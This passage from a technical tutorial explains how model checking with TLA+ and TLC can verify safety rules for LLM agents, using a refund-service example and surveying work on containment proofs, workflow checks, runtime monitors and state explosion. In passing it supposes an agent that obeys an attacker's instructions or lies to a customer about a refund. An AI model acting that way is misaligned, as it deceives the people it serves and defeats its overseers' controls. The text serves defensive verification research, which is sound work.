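| Free-choice agent | Any call, at any moment | Every LLM and every prompt |
| Workflow graph | Any call that a fixed graph allows next | Every LLM, as long as the software keeps to the graph |
| The actual LLM | The LLM's answer to one query per state | That LLM, with those prompts and settings |
| Markov chain | Calls at the frequencies found in recorded runs | Nothing for certain, only an estimate |

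### The free-choice agent

The refund model already contains a free-choice agent. `Next` allows every call on every order at any moment, whatever the customer said and whatever earlier calls returned. Whichever LLM drives the real agent, its software can only execute one of the listed calls or refuse. If $R_L$ is the set of states that the agent can reach with LLM $L$, and $R$ is the set that a free-choice agent can reach, then

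$$R_L \subseteq R \quad \text{for every } L.$$

A rule that is true everywhere in $R$ is therefore true everywhere in $R_L$. This covers LLMs not yet trained and LLMs that follow an attacker's instructions. Randomness makes no difference, because every random run is still one sequence of calls.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem is about the framework, the software that runs the agent loop. The LLM appears in the proof as a procedure with no body that may return any action of the right type. The proof has two parts:

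1. An abstract description of the framework obeys the safety policy for every possible sequence of actions.
2. Every step of a more detailed description matches a step of the abstract one, with the same action and corresponding states before and after.

For any run of the detailed framework with any LLM, the second part builds a matching abstract run one step at a time. The first part guarantees that this abstract run obeys the policy, and the conditions of the theorem then imply that the detailed run obeys it too.

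Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a small framework, with four kinds of action. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only listed tools and take a limited number of steps. Unlike a TLC search, the proof doesn't need a finite list of file names. The checker took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the workflows they tested.

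The guarantee holds only if everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the listed actions, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the shop's agent also has a browser logged in to the payment system, the refund model does not cover refunds the agent makes there. It also does not cover what the agent tells the customer, since an agent can lie about a refund without calling a tool.

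A proof about every LLM can also be vacuous. Moon and Varshney had LLMs write the formal descriptions, and one of their two test workflows didn't fit the template they supplied. When the LLM could read the workflow's code, it left the relevant field blank, so the safety condition was true of an empty record. The proof still passed all three automatic quality checks.

Because the search covers every LLM, it may report runs that no real LLM would produce. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, a blog post about using TLA+ on agents, treats this as a serious drawback because it can be hard to tell a genuine design flaw from an artefact of assuming the worst. It is easy to tell in the refund example, since a customer could plausibly get a refund and then ask to cancel the order. If the model of the tools is right, even a strange counterexample is a sequence that the service would carry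 out on request.

Rules that depend on judgement are a bigger problem. Suppose the shop refunds only faulty goods, and the LLM decides from the customer's message whether they are faulty. A free-choice agent can refund anything, so the search finds a violation immediately. It will keep finding one until ordinary software makes the decision, for example through a guard that requires an inspection record. If the shop can't do that, the developer has to assume something about how the agent behaves.

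### A fixed workflow graph

Some agents have much less freedom because the developer has written the workflow they follow. For example, the software might classify a message, prompt the LLM for a draft, wait for a person to approve the draft and then send it. The LLM may pick a branch, but it can't skip the approval.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks such workflows without executing them. Their software extracts the graph from a program written in any of four common agent frameworks. It first looks for structural faults, such as a step with no way out. It then turns each rule about sequences into a small automaton, which does the job of a monitor variable, and searches all reachable pairs of a graph node and an automaton state. With $|V|$ nodes and $|Q|$ automaton states there are at most $|V| \cdot |Q|$ pairs, and the largest search in their tests visited 24 pairs.

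Xavier and colleagues tested the software on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 steps each. Five had structural faults, and ten lacked a human approval step. They wrote the workflows themselves and put known mistakes in them, so these figures don't show how common such faults are. The more informative result is that the search found a missing review after an email draft in a workflow where ten random runs had all avoided the faulty path.

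The paper also reports that verification takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Those graphs were synthetic, and the 105 milliseconds reported for the largest size covers only the structural checks. The paper gives no timing for a search with rules at that size.

A pass means that no path through the graph breaks the rule, whichever branches the LLM picks. The search treats every branch as possible, so it can raise false alarms, and Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many. A pass no longer holds if the framework adds steps while the agent is working. The result can also depend on how steps are named, because the software recognises a human approval step in the LangGraph framework by the word "human" in its name.

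The rules also need to be written carefully. One of the paper's fifteen sample policies is supposed to require approval for deployments, but its formula requires the approval after the deployment. By the paper's definition, only a second deployment without an approval in between counts as a violation, so an agent that deploys once and never asks for approval would pass.

The graph also contains no records. It may have a refund step, but it doesn't store the order number or the refund count, so it can't express "at most one refund per order". It can express "no cancellation after a refund", but that rule also stops an agent from refunding order 1 and then cancelling order 2. A developer who needs both the workflow and the records could add a variable for the current workflow step to the refund model, and allow each call only at its own step.

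Even then, the check can miss the error if the agent has fewer choices. Suppose the workflow verifies the customer, either refunds or cancels one order, and ends. No path contains both calls, so the check passes. But the shop's records persist after the conversation, so the customer can get a refund today, then go through the workflow again tomorrow and cancel the order. A search will find this only if the model lets the agent start a new conversation and keeps `refunds` from the first.

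### Querying the actual LLM

A search can also use the LLM itself to choose the action in each state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this for three small simulated tasks. The software describes the current state in a prompt, sends it to the LLM and reads the reply as an action. It then adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats the process for each one.

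Once the LLM's choices are fixed, only the chance events of the task remain. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then computes the exact probability of a bad outcome. Gross and colleagues tested five small open LLMs, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters:

| Task | Bad outcome | Reachable states | Probability of the bad outcome |
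|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a taxi with limited fuel | The fuel runs out | 6 to 11 | 0 or 1 |
| Cross a slippery frozen lake | The agent falls into the water | 4 to 17 | 0 to 0.98 |
| Trade on a simplified stock market | The agent loses all its money and stocks | 48 to 691 | 0 to 0.15 |

Each range covers the results for the different LLMs, and the last row leaves out one LLM that hit the five-hour time limit. The LLMs' replies took most of the time. The search with 691 states took 678 seconds, or about a second per state, while an LLM that writes out its reasoning took more than four hours for the 17 states of the lake. Because the LLMs are so small, we can infer little from their failures about the agents of late 2026.

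One of the LLMs never fell into the water because it could reach only four squares of the four-by-four grid. It could not reach the goal either, since any route there from the start passes through at least seven squares.

The method assumes that the LLM is memoryless, meaning its choice depends only on the current state. Gross and colleagues ensure this by leaving all history out of the prompt, and they fix the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. A tool-calling agent's software, by contrast, sends the LLM the whole conversation each time.

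In the refund model, "verified, order open, one refund" is a single state for one order. A real agent could reach it through many different conversations, and the LLM might cancel the order after one of them and decline after another. Querying the LLM once therefore doesn't show everything it might do in that state. If the LLM declines in the one conversation that the search tries, the search never follows `Cancel`, and it reports that no order gets two refunds.

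If the developer made the conversation part of the state, two runs would almost never reach the same state, and the search would have to follow almost every run separately. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) describes how to verify agents with memory, including those built on recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network keeps its memory in a fixed number of values, whereas an LLM's conversation grows with every call.

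A pass from this method therefore covers only one LLM with one prompt template, one set of seeds and one program for reading its replies. Changing any of these means repeating the check. But the method can show things that a model of a free-choice agent cannot, such as how likely a given LLM is to run out of fuel.

### A Markov chain from recorded runs

Recorded runs are another source of probabilities. Wang and colleagues reduce each recorded state to the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, then count how often one set of answers follows another. In their household example, 31 of 184 recorded moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, which gives a probability of 16.85 per cent.

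Rare moves may be missing from the records, and plain counting would give them a probability of zero. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues add a small constant $\alpha$ to the count of every move that makes sense in the domain:

$$\hat{P}(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + \alpha k_i}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from state $s_i$ to state $s_j$, $n_i$ is the total recorded out of $s_i$, and $k_i$ is the number of different moves out of $s_i$ that make sense.

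In the refund example, suppose the records contain 500 moves from "verified, order open, one refund", and none of them is a cancellation. There are two possible moves from that state, because the next call either cancels the order or changes nothing. If $\alpha = 1$, the estimated probability of a cancellation is 1/502, or about 0.2 per cent. If $\alpha = 0.1$, it is about 0.02 per cent. The records give no basis for choosing between these estimates, so the choice of $\alpha$ determines the result.

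More records would reduce the uncertainty, and Wang and colleagues analyse how many runs are needed to learn probabilities close to the true ones. Such bounds assume that future runs resemble the recorded ones. They fail when a customer discovers the double payment and tells others, or when the shop switches to another LLM.

Wang and colleagues' software uses the chain while the agent is working to estimate the chance that the rest of the run stays safe, and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold. They don't present the chain as a proof of safety. In simulated driving, at a setting that raised no false alarms, the software gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation. With household robots, prompting the LLM again after a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the robots still completed 80 per cent of the tasks they completed without it. Halting the robot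 instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent but left more tasks unfinished.

In both domains, danger tends to build up over time, as when a car approaches a junction too fast. But in the shop, a single call takes the order from an acceptable state to one where the refund has been paid twice. A warning before that call is possible, but a guard that checks the refund count would prevent the second payment.

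### The objection that agents plan as they go

Dantas and colleagues argue in their survey that checks before execution can't work for most agents. Static methods need a finite workflow graph specified in advance, but most deployed agents choose each call after seeing the result of the previous one. They call static verification "structurally inapplicable" to such agents and recommend monitoring them while they work.

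They also argue that an LLM picks each token, a short piece of text, from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The verified systems in their survey handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while some research tasks take more than 500.

A good objection to *Agentproof*, and to any method that takes a plan as its input, is that an agent that is just an LLM in a loop has a trivial workflow graph. One step queries the LLM and the other executes whatever tool call it outputs. This graph allows the calls in any order, so the search can't use it to rule out any next call.

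With a free-choice agent, the search requires a finite model of the tools but no plan. With two orders, the refund model has seven possible calls in every state, counting `Verify` once and each other tool once per order. An LLM can phrase its reasoning before `Refund(1)` in countless ways, but the service receives the same call. The length of the plan doesn't matter either, because the search already covers every state that a run of 500 calls could visit.

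The practical evidence for this reply is limited. *AgentVerify*, which Dantas and colleagues include in their survey, also describes the LLM as an oracle that may choose anything. But its evaluation checked recorded runs from 15 scenarios, so it covered only sequences of calls that had occurred. Moon and Varshney proved their result for every sequence, but for a framework with four kinds of action. They leave frameworks with dozens of actions to future work.

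The reply also assumes that the developer can list the tools and describe their effects. A coding agent with a shell can run almost any command, and other agents load new tools while they work. Moon and Varshney note that a framework that offers a general shell can guarantee no more than the shell does. In TLA+, an accurate description of such a tool would let it set every variable to any value, and the search would find a way to violate almost every rule in one step. For these agents, the advice of Dantas and colleagues still applies unless the developer replaces the shell with narrower tools or confines it so that it can't access the records that matter.

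A free-choice search also can't check whether the calls serve the customer's request. If the customer asks for a refund on order 1 and the agent refunds order 2 instead, `AtMostOnce` is still true. A rule against this mistake would need a variable for what the customer wanted, and in most deployments the LLM would have to fill it in.

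## Running TLC and reading its answer

To check the refund model, TLC also needs a short configuration file. The file gives `Orders` a value and names the starting condition, the next-state relation and the rule:

```
CONSTANT  Orders = {1, 2}
INIT      Init
NEXT      Next
INVARIANT AtMostOnce
```

TLC then either reports that it found no error or prints a sequence of states that ends in a violation. Either result can be misleading, because TLC may have found no error only because a typo disabled much of the model, or the sequence may include a step that the real service would reject.

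### The search

TLC keeps a queue of states it still has to explore and a set, `seen`, of all the states it has reached. As Yu and colleagues explain, the queue holds complete states because TLC needs the values of the variables to work out the possible next states. To save space, `seen` holds only a fingerprint of each state, a 64-bit number computed from those values. If two states shared a fingerprint, TLC would skip one of them. Each entry in `seen` also links to its parent, the state from which TLC first reached it.

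```
for each state s that satisfies Init:
    add s to seen, with no parent
    if s breaks the invariant: report s and stop
    add s to the end of the queue

while the queue is not empty:
    remove the first state s from the queue
    if s has no next state: report a deadlock and stop
    for each next state t of s:
        if t is not in seen:
            add t to seen, with s as its parent
            if t breaks the invariant: report the route to t and stop
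            add t to the end of the queue

report that there is no error
```

*TLC Model Checking spec for safety checking* (2019) gives a similar version in PlusCal, a notation that looks like program code and translates into TLA+. TLC can therefore check a simplified description of its own algorithm.

To find the states that can follow `s`, TLC splits `Next` into alternatives. The refund model has seven, one for each possible call. For each alternative, TLC fills in the current values and works out the next ones from the formula. If a condition on the current state is false, the alternative gives no next state.

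When TLC finds a violation, it follows the parent links back to a starting state, which gives it a list of fingerprints. The fingerprints don't contain the values of the variables, so TLC runs the model forward again from the start, and at each step it keeps the next state whose fingerprint is on the list.

### The double refund

In the starting state the customer is unverified, so the service refuses every refund and cancellation, and only `Verify` leads to a new state. From there TLC finds four more, because the agent can refund or cancel either order. It then explores the state in which the agent has refunded order 1, tries `Cancel(1)`, and stops:

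| Call | `verified` | `status[1]` | `refunds[1]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | FALSE | open | 0 |
| `Verify` | TRUE | open | 0 |
| `Refund(1)` | TRUE | open | 1 |
| `Cancel(1)` | TRUE | cancelled | 2 |

The service permits each of these calls, and the shop pays for the order twice. If TLC tries the calls in the order `Next` lists them, the bad state is only the nineteenth it generates, counting repeats.

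### Why the route is a shortest one

TLC takes states off the queue in the order they entered it, so it explores the starting state, then every state one call away, then every state two calls away, and so on. This is called breadth-first search. If the nearest violation is three calls away, TLC finds it while exploring the states two calls away, before it explores anything further out. Each parent link goes back exactly one level, so the reported route has three calls.

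Short counterexamples are much easier to read, but finding one can take a long time. Kuppe (2023), in *TLA+*, describes an error in a distributed system that could leave it with several leaders at once. TLC's breadth-first search took two days on a powerful machine to find a counterexample of 29 states. After some tuning, which included making simulated failures rarer, random exploration found the same error in about ten minutes, with a counterexample of 89 states.

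TLC can also run several workers, which are threads that take states from the same queue. Kuppe's *TLCMC* (2026), a newer version of the PlusCal description, models $K$ workers by letting the search take any of the first $K$ states in the queue. It requires the counterexample to be as short as possible only when $K = 1$.

In the refund example, TLC running with three workers can report a longer route to the error instead of a shorter one. Two workers might be slow to explore the states that follow `Refund(1)` and `Refund(2)`. Meanwhile, the third explores the states that follow `Cancel(1)` and `Cancel(2)`, moves on to the next level, and reports `Verify`, `Cancel(1)`, `Refund(2)`, `Cancel(2)`. The cancellation of order 1 has nothing to do with the error, but a reader has to work that out.

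A new user complained that TLC had solved a puzzle in nine steps when seven were enough. Lamport replied in *DieHarder3 alternative solutions (new user)* (2017) that the search is only approximately breadth-first with several workers, and asked the user to try again with one. A completed search for invariant violations covers the same states with any number of workers, so a developer can use many workers to look for errors and one to get a readable counterexample.

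### The repaired model

The shop wants customers to be able to cancel an order after a refund, so `Cancel` should still close the order but return money only if there has been no refund:

```
Cancel(o) ==
  IF verified /\ status[o] = "open"
  THEN /\ status'  = [status EXCEPT ![o] = "cancelled"]
       /\ refunds' = [refunds EXCEPT ![o] = IF @ = 0 THEN 1 ELSE @]
       /\ UNCHANGED verified
  ELSE UNCHANGED vars
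```

TLC now finds no error. For a verified customer, each order is in one of three conditions: untouched (open, no refund), refunded (open, one refund) or cancelled (closed, one refund). Two orders give $3^2 = 9$ combinations, and the starting state makes ten. This table gives the fewest calls that lead to each of the nine:

| | Order 2 untouched | Order 2 refunded | Order 2 cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
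| **Order 1 untouched** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Order 1 refunded** | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Order 1 cancelled** | 2 | 3 | 3 |

TLC reports 71 states generated and 10 distinct states. The 71 are the starting state plus the results of making seven calls from each of the ten distinct states. Most of these calls lead to a state that TLC has already found. TLC also reports a depth of 4 because it counts the states along a route, not the three calls between them.

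There are $7^{10}$, or 282,475,249, possible sequences of ten calls, and the search covers all of them. Let $R$ be the set of ten states. The start is in $R$, and TLC has checked that

$$\mathit{next}(s, c) \in R \quad \text{for every state } s \in R \text{ and every call } c.$$

That is only 70 cases. Every call from a state in $R$ leads to a state in $R$, so no sequence of calls can leave the set. `AtMostOnce` is true in all ten states, so it holds throughout a run of any length.

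Random testing would have found the original error easily, because in the unrepaired model the agent pays for an order twice in about 65 million of the ten-call sequences, or 23 per cent. But random tests can't show that the repair works for every sequence.

### Checking that a pass means something

Suppose the developer had typed `"Open"` instead of `"open"` in the condition of the original, faulty `Cancel`. No order has the status `"Open"`, so no cancellation could succeed in the model. TLC would find five reachable states and no error, even though the real service still pays customers twice.

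Statistics for each call reveal this mistake. Kuppe, Lamport and Ricketts (2019), in *The TLA+ Toolbox*, describe a profiler that counts how many states each part of `Next` generated and how many of them were new. In their example, TLC tested whether one action was possible 153 times, and the action never produced a state. They conclude that either the specification has an error or the user can delete the action. The refund model would give these counts:

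| Call | Repaired model: generated | Repaired model: new | Misspelt model: generated | Misspelt model: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Verify` | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| `GetOrder` | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| `Refund` | 20 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| `Cancel` | 20 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

The number of generated states is never zero here, because the model treats a refused call as a step that changes nothing, so the developer has to look at the number of new states instead. `GetOrder` should have none, since it only reads, but `Cancel` should have some. TLC counts each new state under the call that reached it first, so the split between `Refund` and `Cancel` depends on the order of the search. Collecting these statistics slows TLC down, so it makes sense to collect them only on small models.

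Even when every call works, a rule can also pass because its condition is never true. This is called a vacuous pass. The rule about refunds with the status "issued" passed this way, since no refund ever had that status. For a rule of the form "if $P$ then $Q$", replacing $Q$ with `FALSE` and running TLC again is a quick way to check whether $P$ is true in any reachable state. If the rule still passes, $P$ is never true.

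Vacuous passes are common in early work. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa found that about a fifth of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. The second finding may not hold generally, since *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which the people doing the verification did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. For example, a shop might check a model with one customer against a file that includes a rule about other customers' orders. The rule passes vacuously there, which is fine as long as another model tests it properly.

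### Invariants that ought to fail

Developers can also use TLC to confirm that the agent can still do its job. They write an invariant that says a useful outcome never happens, and hope that TLC refutes it. *Model-Checking Safety Properties* does this with a puzzle about a three-gallon and a five-gallon jug. The invariant says that neither jug ever holds four gallons, and the counterexample is the solution to the puzzle. For the shop, the invariant could be that every order stays open:

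```
StaysOpen == \A o \in Orders : status[o] = "open"
```

TLC should answer with `Verify`, `Cancel(1)`. With the misspelt condition it would report no error, and the developer would know that cancellation doesn't work.

This test can miss a fix that blocks too much. Suppose the developer had instead fixed the double refund by refusing to cancel any order that already has a refund. `AtMostOnce` would pass, and TLC would find the same ten states, because the agent can still cancel an untouched order. `StaysOpen` would fail as hoped. But a customer who has received a refund could never close the order, which the shop wanted to allow.

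The two repairs differ in the steps they allow, so a test has to start from a state where that difference shows. The developer can start TLC from a state where the customer is verified and both orders are open with one refund each, then check `StaysOpen` again. With the repair that the shop chose, TLC finds a violation after one call. The invariant passes with the stricter repair, so these orders can never be closed under it.

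### Deadlock reports

TLC also reports a deadlock when it reaches a state with no next state, unless the user turns this check off. A deadlock may mean that a condition is too strict, or just that the run has finished, for example because the conversation has ended and the model allows no further steps. The usual remedy in the second case is to add a step that is possible only at the end and changes nothing, as the TLA+ translation in *TLC Model Checking spec for safety checking* does.

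The refund model can't produce a deadlock report at all, because the agent can always make a call and have the service refuse it. If a mistake made the service refuse everything, TLC would see seven possible steps in every state and no deadlock. An extra invariant restores the check:

```
NotStuck == \/ \A o \in Orders : status[o] = "cancelled"
            \/ ENABLED <<Next>>_vars
```

The second line is true if some call would change at least one variable. The rule allows the agent to run out of such calls only once every order is cancelled. The repaired model satisfies this rule, but the stricter repair violates it because it gets stuck with two refunded orders that nobody can cancel.

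### Sorting counterexamples

When TLC does report a violation, the developer still has to find out what is at fault. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, faced this question when they used TLC to check protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another. They built their models from the protocols' documentation and sorted the counterexamples into five categories. This is how the double refund could fall into each of them:

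| Category | What it means | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-Fail | The documented design allows the violation, because a requirement is missing or too weak | The documentation says that cancelling returns the price, and doesn't mention earlier refunds |
| Impl-Fail | The documentation forbids the violation, but the software permits it | The documentation promises at most one refund, but the service pays twice |
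| Both-Fail | The documentation is too weak and the software is also unsafe | The documentation doesn't mention earlier refunds, and a test order gets two payments |
| Model-Fail | The model contains an unsupported assumption | The service checks for earlier refunds, and the developer left the check out of the model |
| Ambiguity-Fail | The documentation doesn't settle what should happen | Cancelling returns "the amount due", which may or may not take a refund into account |

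TLC's counterexample looks the same in all five categories. Reading the documentation is enough to distinguish some of them, but telling a Spec-Fail from a Both-Fail requires testing the real software. Zheng and Zhang replay counterexamples against the software for this reason. The shop's developer could make the same three calls on a test order and see how much money comes back.

Impl-Fail is a slightly odd category for a model built from documentation. If the documentation forbids a second payment, a model that follows it won't include one, and TLC will report a pass even if the code allows it. TLC produces a counterexample for this fault only if the model describes what the code does. Otherwise, someone still has to test the service.

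Model-Fail is easier to recognise if the developer has recorded where each part of the model came from. Zheng and Zhang trace every action to a clause in the documentation, an assumption about the environment or a stated ability of the attacker. For one protocol they extracted 37 clauses from eight documents. They rank binding text above schemas, diagrams and code, and record conflicts between sources as ambiguities. If a step in a counterexample has no source, the developer should suspect the model first.

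Their models also separate the protocol's own actions from accidents, such as an expired login, and from attacks, so a reader can see whether a violation requires an attacker. The double refund can happen without one.

It also matters who promised to keep the rule. Zheng and Zhang label each rule by whether the protocol requires it, recommends it or does not address it. If an outside company runs the shop's payment service and never promised to limit refunds, the double refund does not breach the company's documentation. The shop can ask for a change, but it needs its own guard in the meantime.

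TLC normally stops at the first violation, so a run that checks several rules may leave most of them undecided. Zheng and Zhang therefore run TLC separately for each rule, which gives them one counterexample for every rule that fails. A rule may fail in ways its counterexample doesn't show, so the developer has to run the check again after each repair.

For a Model-Fail, the developer corrects only the model. For a design or implementation fault, the developer must also change the service, because editing `Cancel` in the model is enough to make TLC report success even if the service still has the fault.

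## When there are too many states

The repaired refund model has ten reachable states with two orders. Once the customer is verified, each order is in one of three conditions, so a model with $n$ orders has $3^n$ states plus the starting state, or $1 + 3^n$ in total. The agent can make $3n + 1$ calls in every state, and TLC has to compute the result of each.

| Orders | Reachable states | Calls to try |
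|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 70 |
| 5 | 244 | 3,904 |
| 10 | 59,050 | 1,830,550 |
| 15 | 14,348,908 | about 660 million |
| 20 | 3,486,784,402 | about 213 billion |

The number of states grows exponentially as a model gains variables, objects or participants, which researchers call state-space explosion. The developer only has to lengthen one list in the configuration file to get from the first row to the last.

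Models of concurrent software can grow even faster. *State Space Explosion* (Kuppe, 2018) gives figures for a lock from the Linux kernel. The model has 7 states with one process, about 10,000 with two, and about 36 million with three. TLC searched the three-process model in about six minutes. With four processes there are more than 12 billion states, and the search took days on a machine with 32 cores. At the speed of the three-process run, searching the refund model with twenty orders would take about ten hours.

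The search takes time proportional to the number of states and steps, but a short description can have a huge number of states. A model with $k$ yes-or-no variables takes about $k$ lines to write and can have $2^k$ states, so the running time can be exponential in the size of the description. More computers help only a little. *TLC* can split a search over dozens of machines, which *TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic* (2019) describes as a partial remedy. But each extra order in the shop triples the number of states, so three times as many machines would let the search handle only one more order.

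### Fingerprint collisions

The fingerprints of 3.5 billion states take up 28 gigabytes, which a large server can hold. But at this size, a pass is no longer quite certain, because TLC skips any state whose 64-bit fingerprint matches an earlier one. For $d$ distinct states, the usual "birthday" estimate of the chance that at least two share a fingerprint is

$$P \approx 1 - e^{-d^2/(2 \cdot 2^{64})}.$$

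With twenty orders, the probability of a collision is about 28 per cent. Siegfried calculates in *Collision probability of TLC state computation* that it reaches 1 per cent at about 609 million states, which the refund model passes between 18 and 19 orders.

TLC prints its own estimate of the collision probability at the end of a run. In *Fingerprint collision probability?*, McCauliff (2019) asked what the estimate meant, and Kuppe replied with the formula $d(g-d)/2^{64}$, where $g$ is the number of states generated, counting repeats. For two orders, this gives about $3 \times 10^{-17}$. For twenty orders, it gives about 40, which can't be a probability. The formula counts every repeat as another chance of a collision, but a repeated state gets the same fingerprint as before. In a model with 61 calls per state, nearly all the states TLC generates are repeats.

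Even if the chance of a collision is 28 per cent, the chance of a wrong answer is much smaller. A collision usually hides only one state out of billions, because TLC can reach that state's successors by other routes. It would cause a false pass only if it hid every violation. Kuppe advises anyone still worried to run TLC again with a different seed for the fingerprints, because two states that collided in the first run are extremely unlikely to collide again.

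### Longer plans don't always mean more states

Whether the number of states grows exponentially with the length of an agent's plan, as Dantas and colleagues argue, depends on what the model stores. If each state contains a log of all the calls so far, then two different histories never lead to the same state. The refund model with two orders allows seven calls at any moment, so the number of logs with up to ten calls is

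$$\sum_{k=0}^{10} 7^k = \frac{7^{11}-1}{6} = 329{,}554{,}457.$$

For up to twenty calls, there are about $9 \times 10^{16}$ states. But if the model stores only the service's own records, it has ten states however long the agent runs.

This is consistent with Dantas and colleagues' own table, which gives the complexity of checking a single agent against a temporal-logic rule as $|M| \cdot 2^{O(|\varphi|)}$, where $|M|$ is the size of the model and $|\varphi|$ the length of the rule. Plan length affects the complexity only if it makes the model bigger.

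A rule about past calls needs some memory, but one monitor bit at most doubles the number of states. A developer might also want a log to make counterexamples easier to read. The log isn't necessary, because TLC already reconstructs the steps that lead to a violation. A developer who keeps one can use a TLC setting called a view to leave it out of the fingerprint, so that states that differ only in their logs count as one. This is safe only if neither the rule nor any later step depends on the log.

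We therefore can't infer how many states a model checker can handle from the survey's finding that verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed demonstrated model checking on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions, such as repairing a large program.

Adding agents doesn't always add states. Two free-choice agents that use the same refund tools for the same verified customer reach the same ten states as one agent. The number grows when each agent has its own records. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) models agents that each keep a copy of a shared document, and adapts the rules that processors use to keep their memory caches in agreement. With three agents and one document, TLC reportedly explored about 2,400 states and found no violation. Parakhin believes the rules also hold for ten agents but doesn't claim it, since the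 search covered only three.

TLC has handled searches millions of times larger, so this run was nowhere near its limit. A more serious problem is that the specification printed in the paper could not have produced this result. One of its rules limits how out of date an agent's copy may become, and an agent breaks it by reading the document five times in a row. Nothing in the printed specification stops the counters from growing forever, so the number of states would be infinite. The paper also says that TLC finds two agents writing at once if a safeguard is missing. That can't happen in the printed specification, because every write already invalidates all the other copies. Parakhin may have checked a different version, or one with extra limits. Anyone who publishes a state count should also publish the exact model and its bounds.

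### Symmetry

The refund tools treat all orders alike. Swapping the order numbers turns the state where only order 1 has a refund into the state where only order 2 has one, so if one can lead to a violation, so can the other. Symmetry reduction explores one state from each group of states that differ only in how the orders are numbered. In *An introduction to symmetry in TLA+*, Vanlightly (2024) uses it to reduce a model of two counters from 9 states to 6. The nine verified states of the refund model with two orders also fall into six groups.

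What distinguishes one group from another is how many orders are untouched, how many are refunded and how many are cancelled. There are $\binom{n+2}{2}$ ways to divide $n$ orders among three conditions, so the number of states falls from $1 + 3^n$ to

$$1 + \binom{n+2}{2},$$

which is 232 for twenty orders.

TLC can't do this reduction for twenty orders. To find which group a state belongs to, it tries every arrangement of the orders, and twenty orders have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ arrangements. Kuppe's slides give a default limit of nine. Even with nine orders, the reduction would take more work than it saved. The number of states would fall from 19,684 to 56, but TLC would have to build 362,880 arrangements for each of the roughly 1,570 states it generated, or about 570 million in all. Without symmetry reduction, it would generate only about 551,000 states.

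Users have run into this problem. In *The effect of symmetry sets on TLC performance*, Pressler (2015) measured a run that spent over 99.5 per cent of its time on rearrangements, using a model with three symmetric sets of three, three and six elements. TLC ran much faster without any symmetry, and fastest with only one symmetric set, of three elements. In *Computations before simulation starts*, Xiao (2023) got an error about a set with more than a million elements, then raised the limit and waited about an hour for the run to begin.

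The developer can avoid the rearrangements by writing a model that stores the counts directly. A cancellation after a refund would then look like this:

```
CancelRefunded ==
  /\ verified /\ refunded > 0
  /\ refunded'  = refunded - 1
  /\ cancelled' = cancelled + 1
  /\ UNCHANGED <<verified, untouched, paidTwice>>
```

The variable `paidTwice` counts the orders with two refunds, and it must stay at zero. In a model of the original, faulty service, this step would add one to `paidTwice` instead of `cancelled`. Without that variable, the model couldn't represent a double refund, and the faulty service would pass the check.

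Declaring a set symmetric is safe only if its members are interchangeable. TLC doesn't check this, and the TLA+ Toolbox help page *Model Values and Symmetry* warns that TLC can miss errors if they aren't. Suppose the refund tool refuses any customer who has already had money back, the double payment affects only express orders, and the developer declares the model's one standard order and one express order interchangeable. TLC may then explore the refund of the standard order, treat the refund of the express order as the same state, and never find the double payment. The help page also says not to use symmetry when checking liveness rules, because it can hide errors or report errors that don't exist.

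### Skipping equivalent sequences

Refunding order 1 and then order 2 has the same result as refunding them in the reverse order. Partial-order reduction follows only one of the two sequences. TLC already stores their shared final state only once, so the saving comes from skipping intermediate states, such as the one in which only order 2 has a refund.

A rule might be broken only in one of the skipped states, so a tool that uses this method has to work out which steps affect the rule and keep every sequence that could change whether it holds. For `AtMostOnce`, this would limit how many states the tool could skip, because every successful refund changes a variable in the rule. In any case, TLC didn't implement partial-order reduction as of July 2022 (Merz 2022, *Pluscal-2*).

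### Leaving out detail

Besides grouping argument values into classes, a developer can remove whole variables from the model. The repaired model doesn't need `status` to check `AtMostOnce`. Without it, each order either has a refund or doesn't, so twenty orders give $1 + 2^{20}$, or 1,048,577, states instead of 3.5 billion. `Cancel` is now possible at any time after verification, so the coarser model allows everything the detailed one does and more. If the coarser model contains no violation, neither does the detailed one.

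Its violations, however, may be false alarms. Suppose the shop had fixed the double payment by removing the `Refund` tool and keeping the original `Cancel`. Only the order's status would then prevent a second payment. A model without `status` would let the agent cancel the same order twice, and TLC would report two refunds. If the developer replayed those calls in the detailed model, the service would refuse the second cancellation, which would show that the violation was a false alarm. The developer would then put `status` back and search again.

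Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automates this loop. Software searches a coarse model, tests each counterexample against the detailed one, and adds just enough detail to exclude any false alarm. Dantas and colleagues suggest it as a research direction for agents. They would leave out low-risk actions, such as read-only queries, and focus on dangerous ones. In the refund model, removing `GetOrder` would reduce the calls to try by about a third but would not reduce the number of states, so larger reductions have to come from simplifying the variables. In the worst case, the loop restores every detail and the model is again too big to search.

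### Searching to a limited depth

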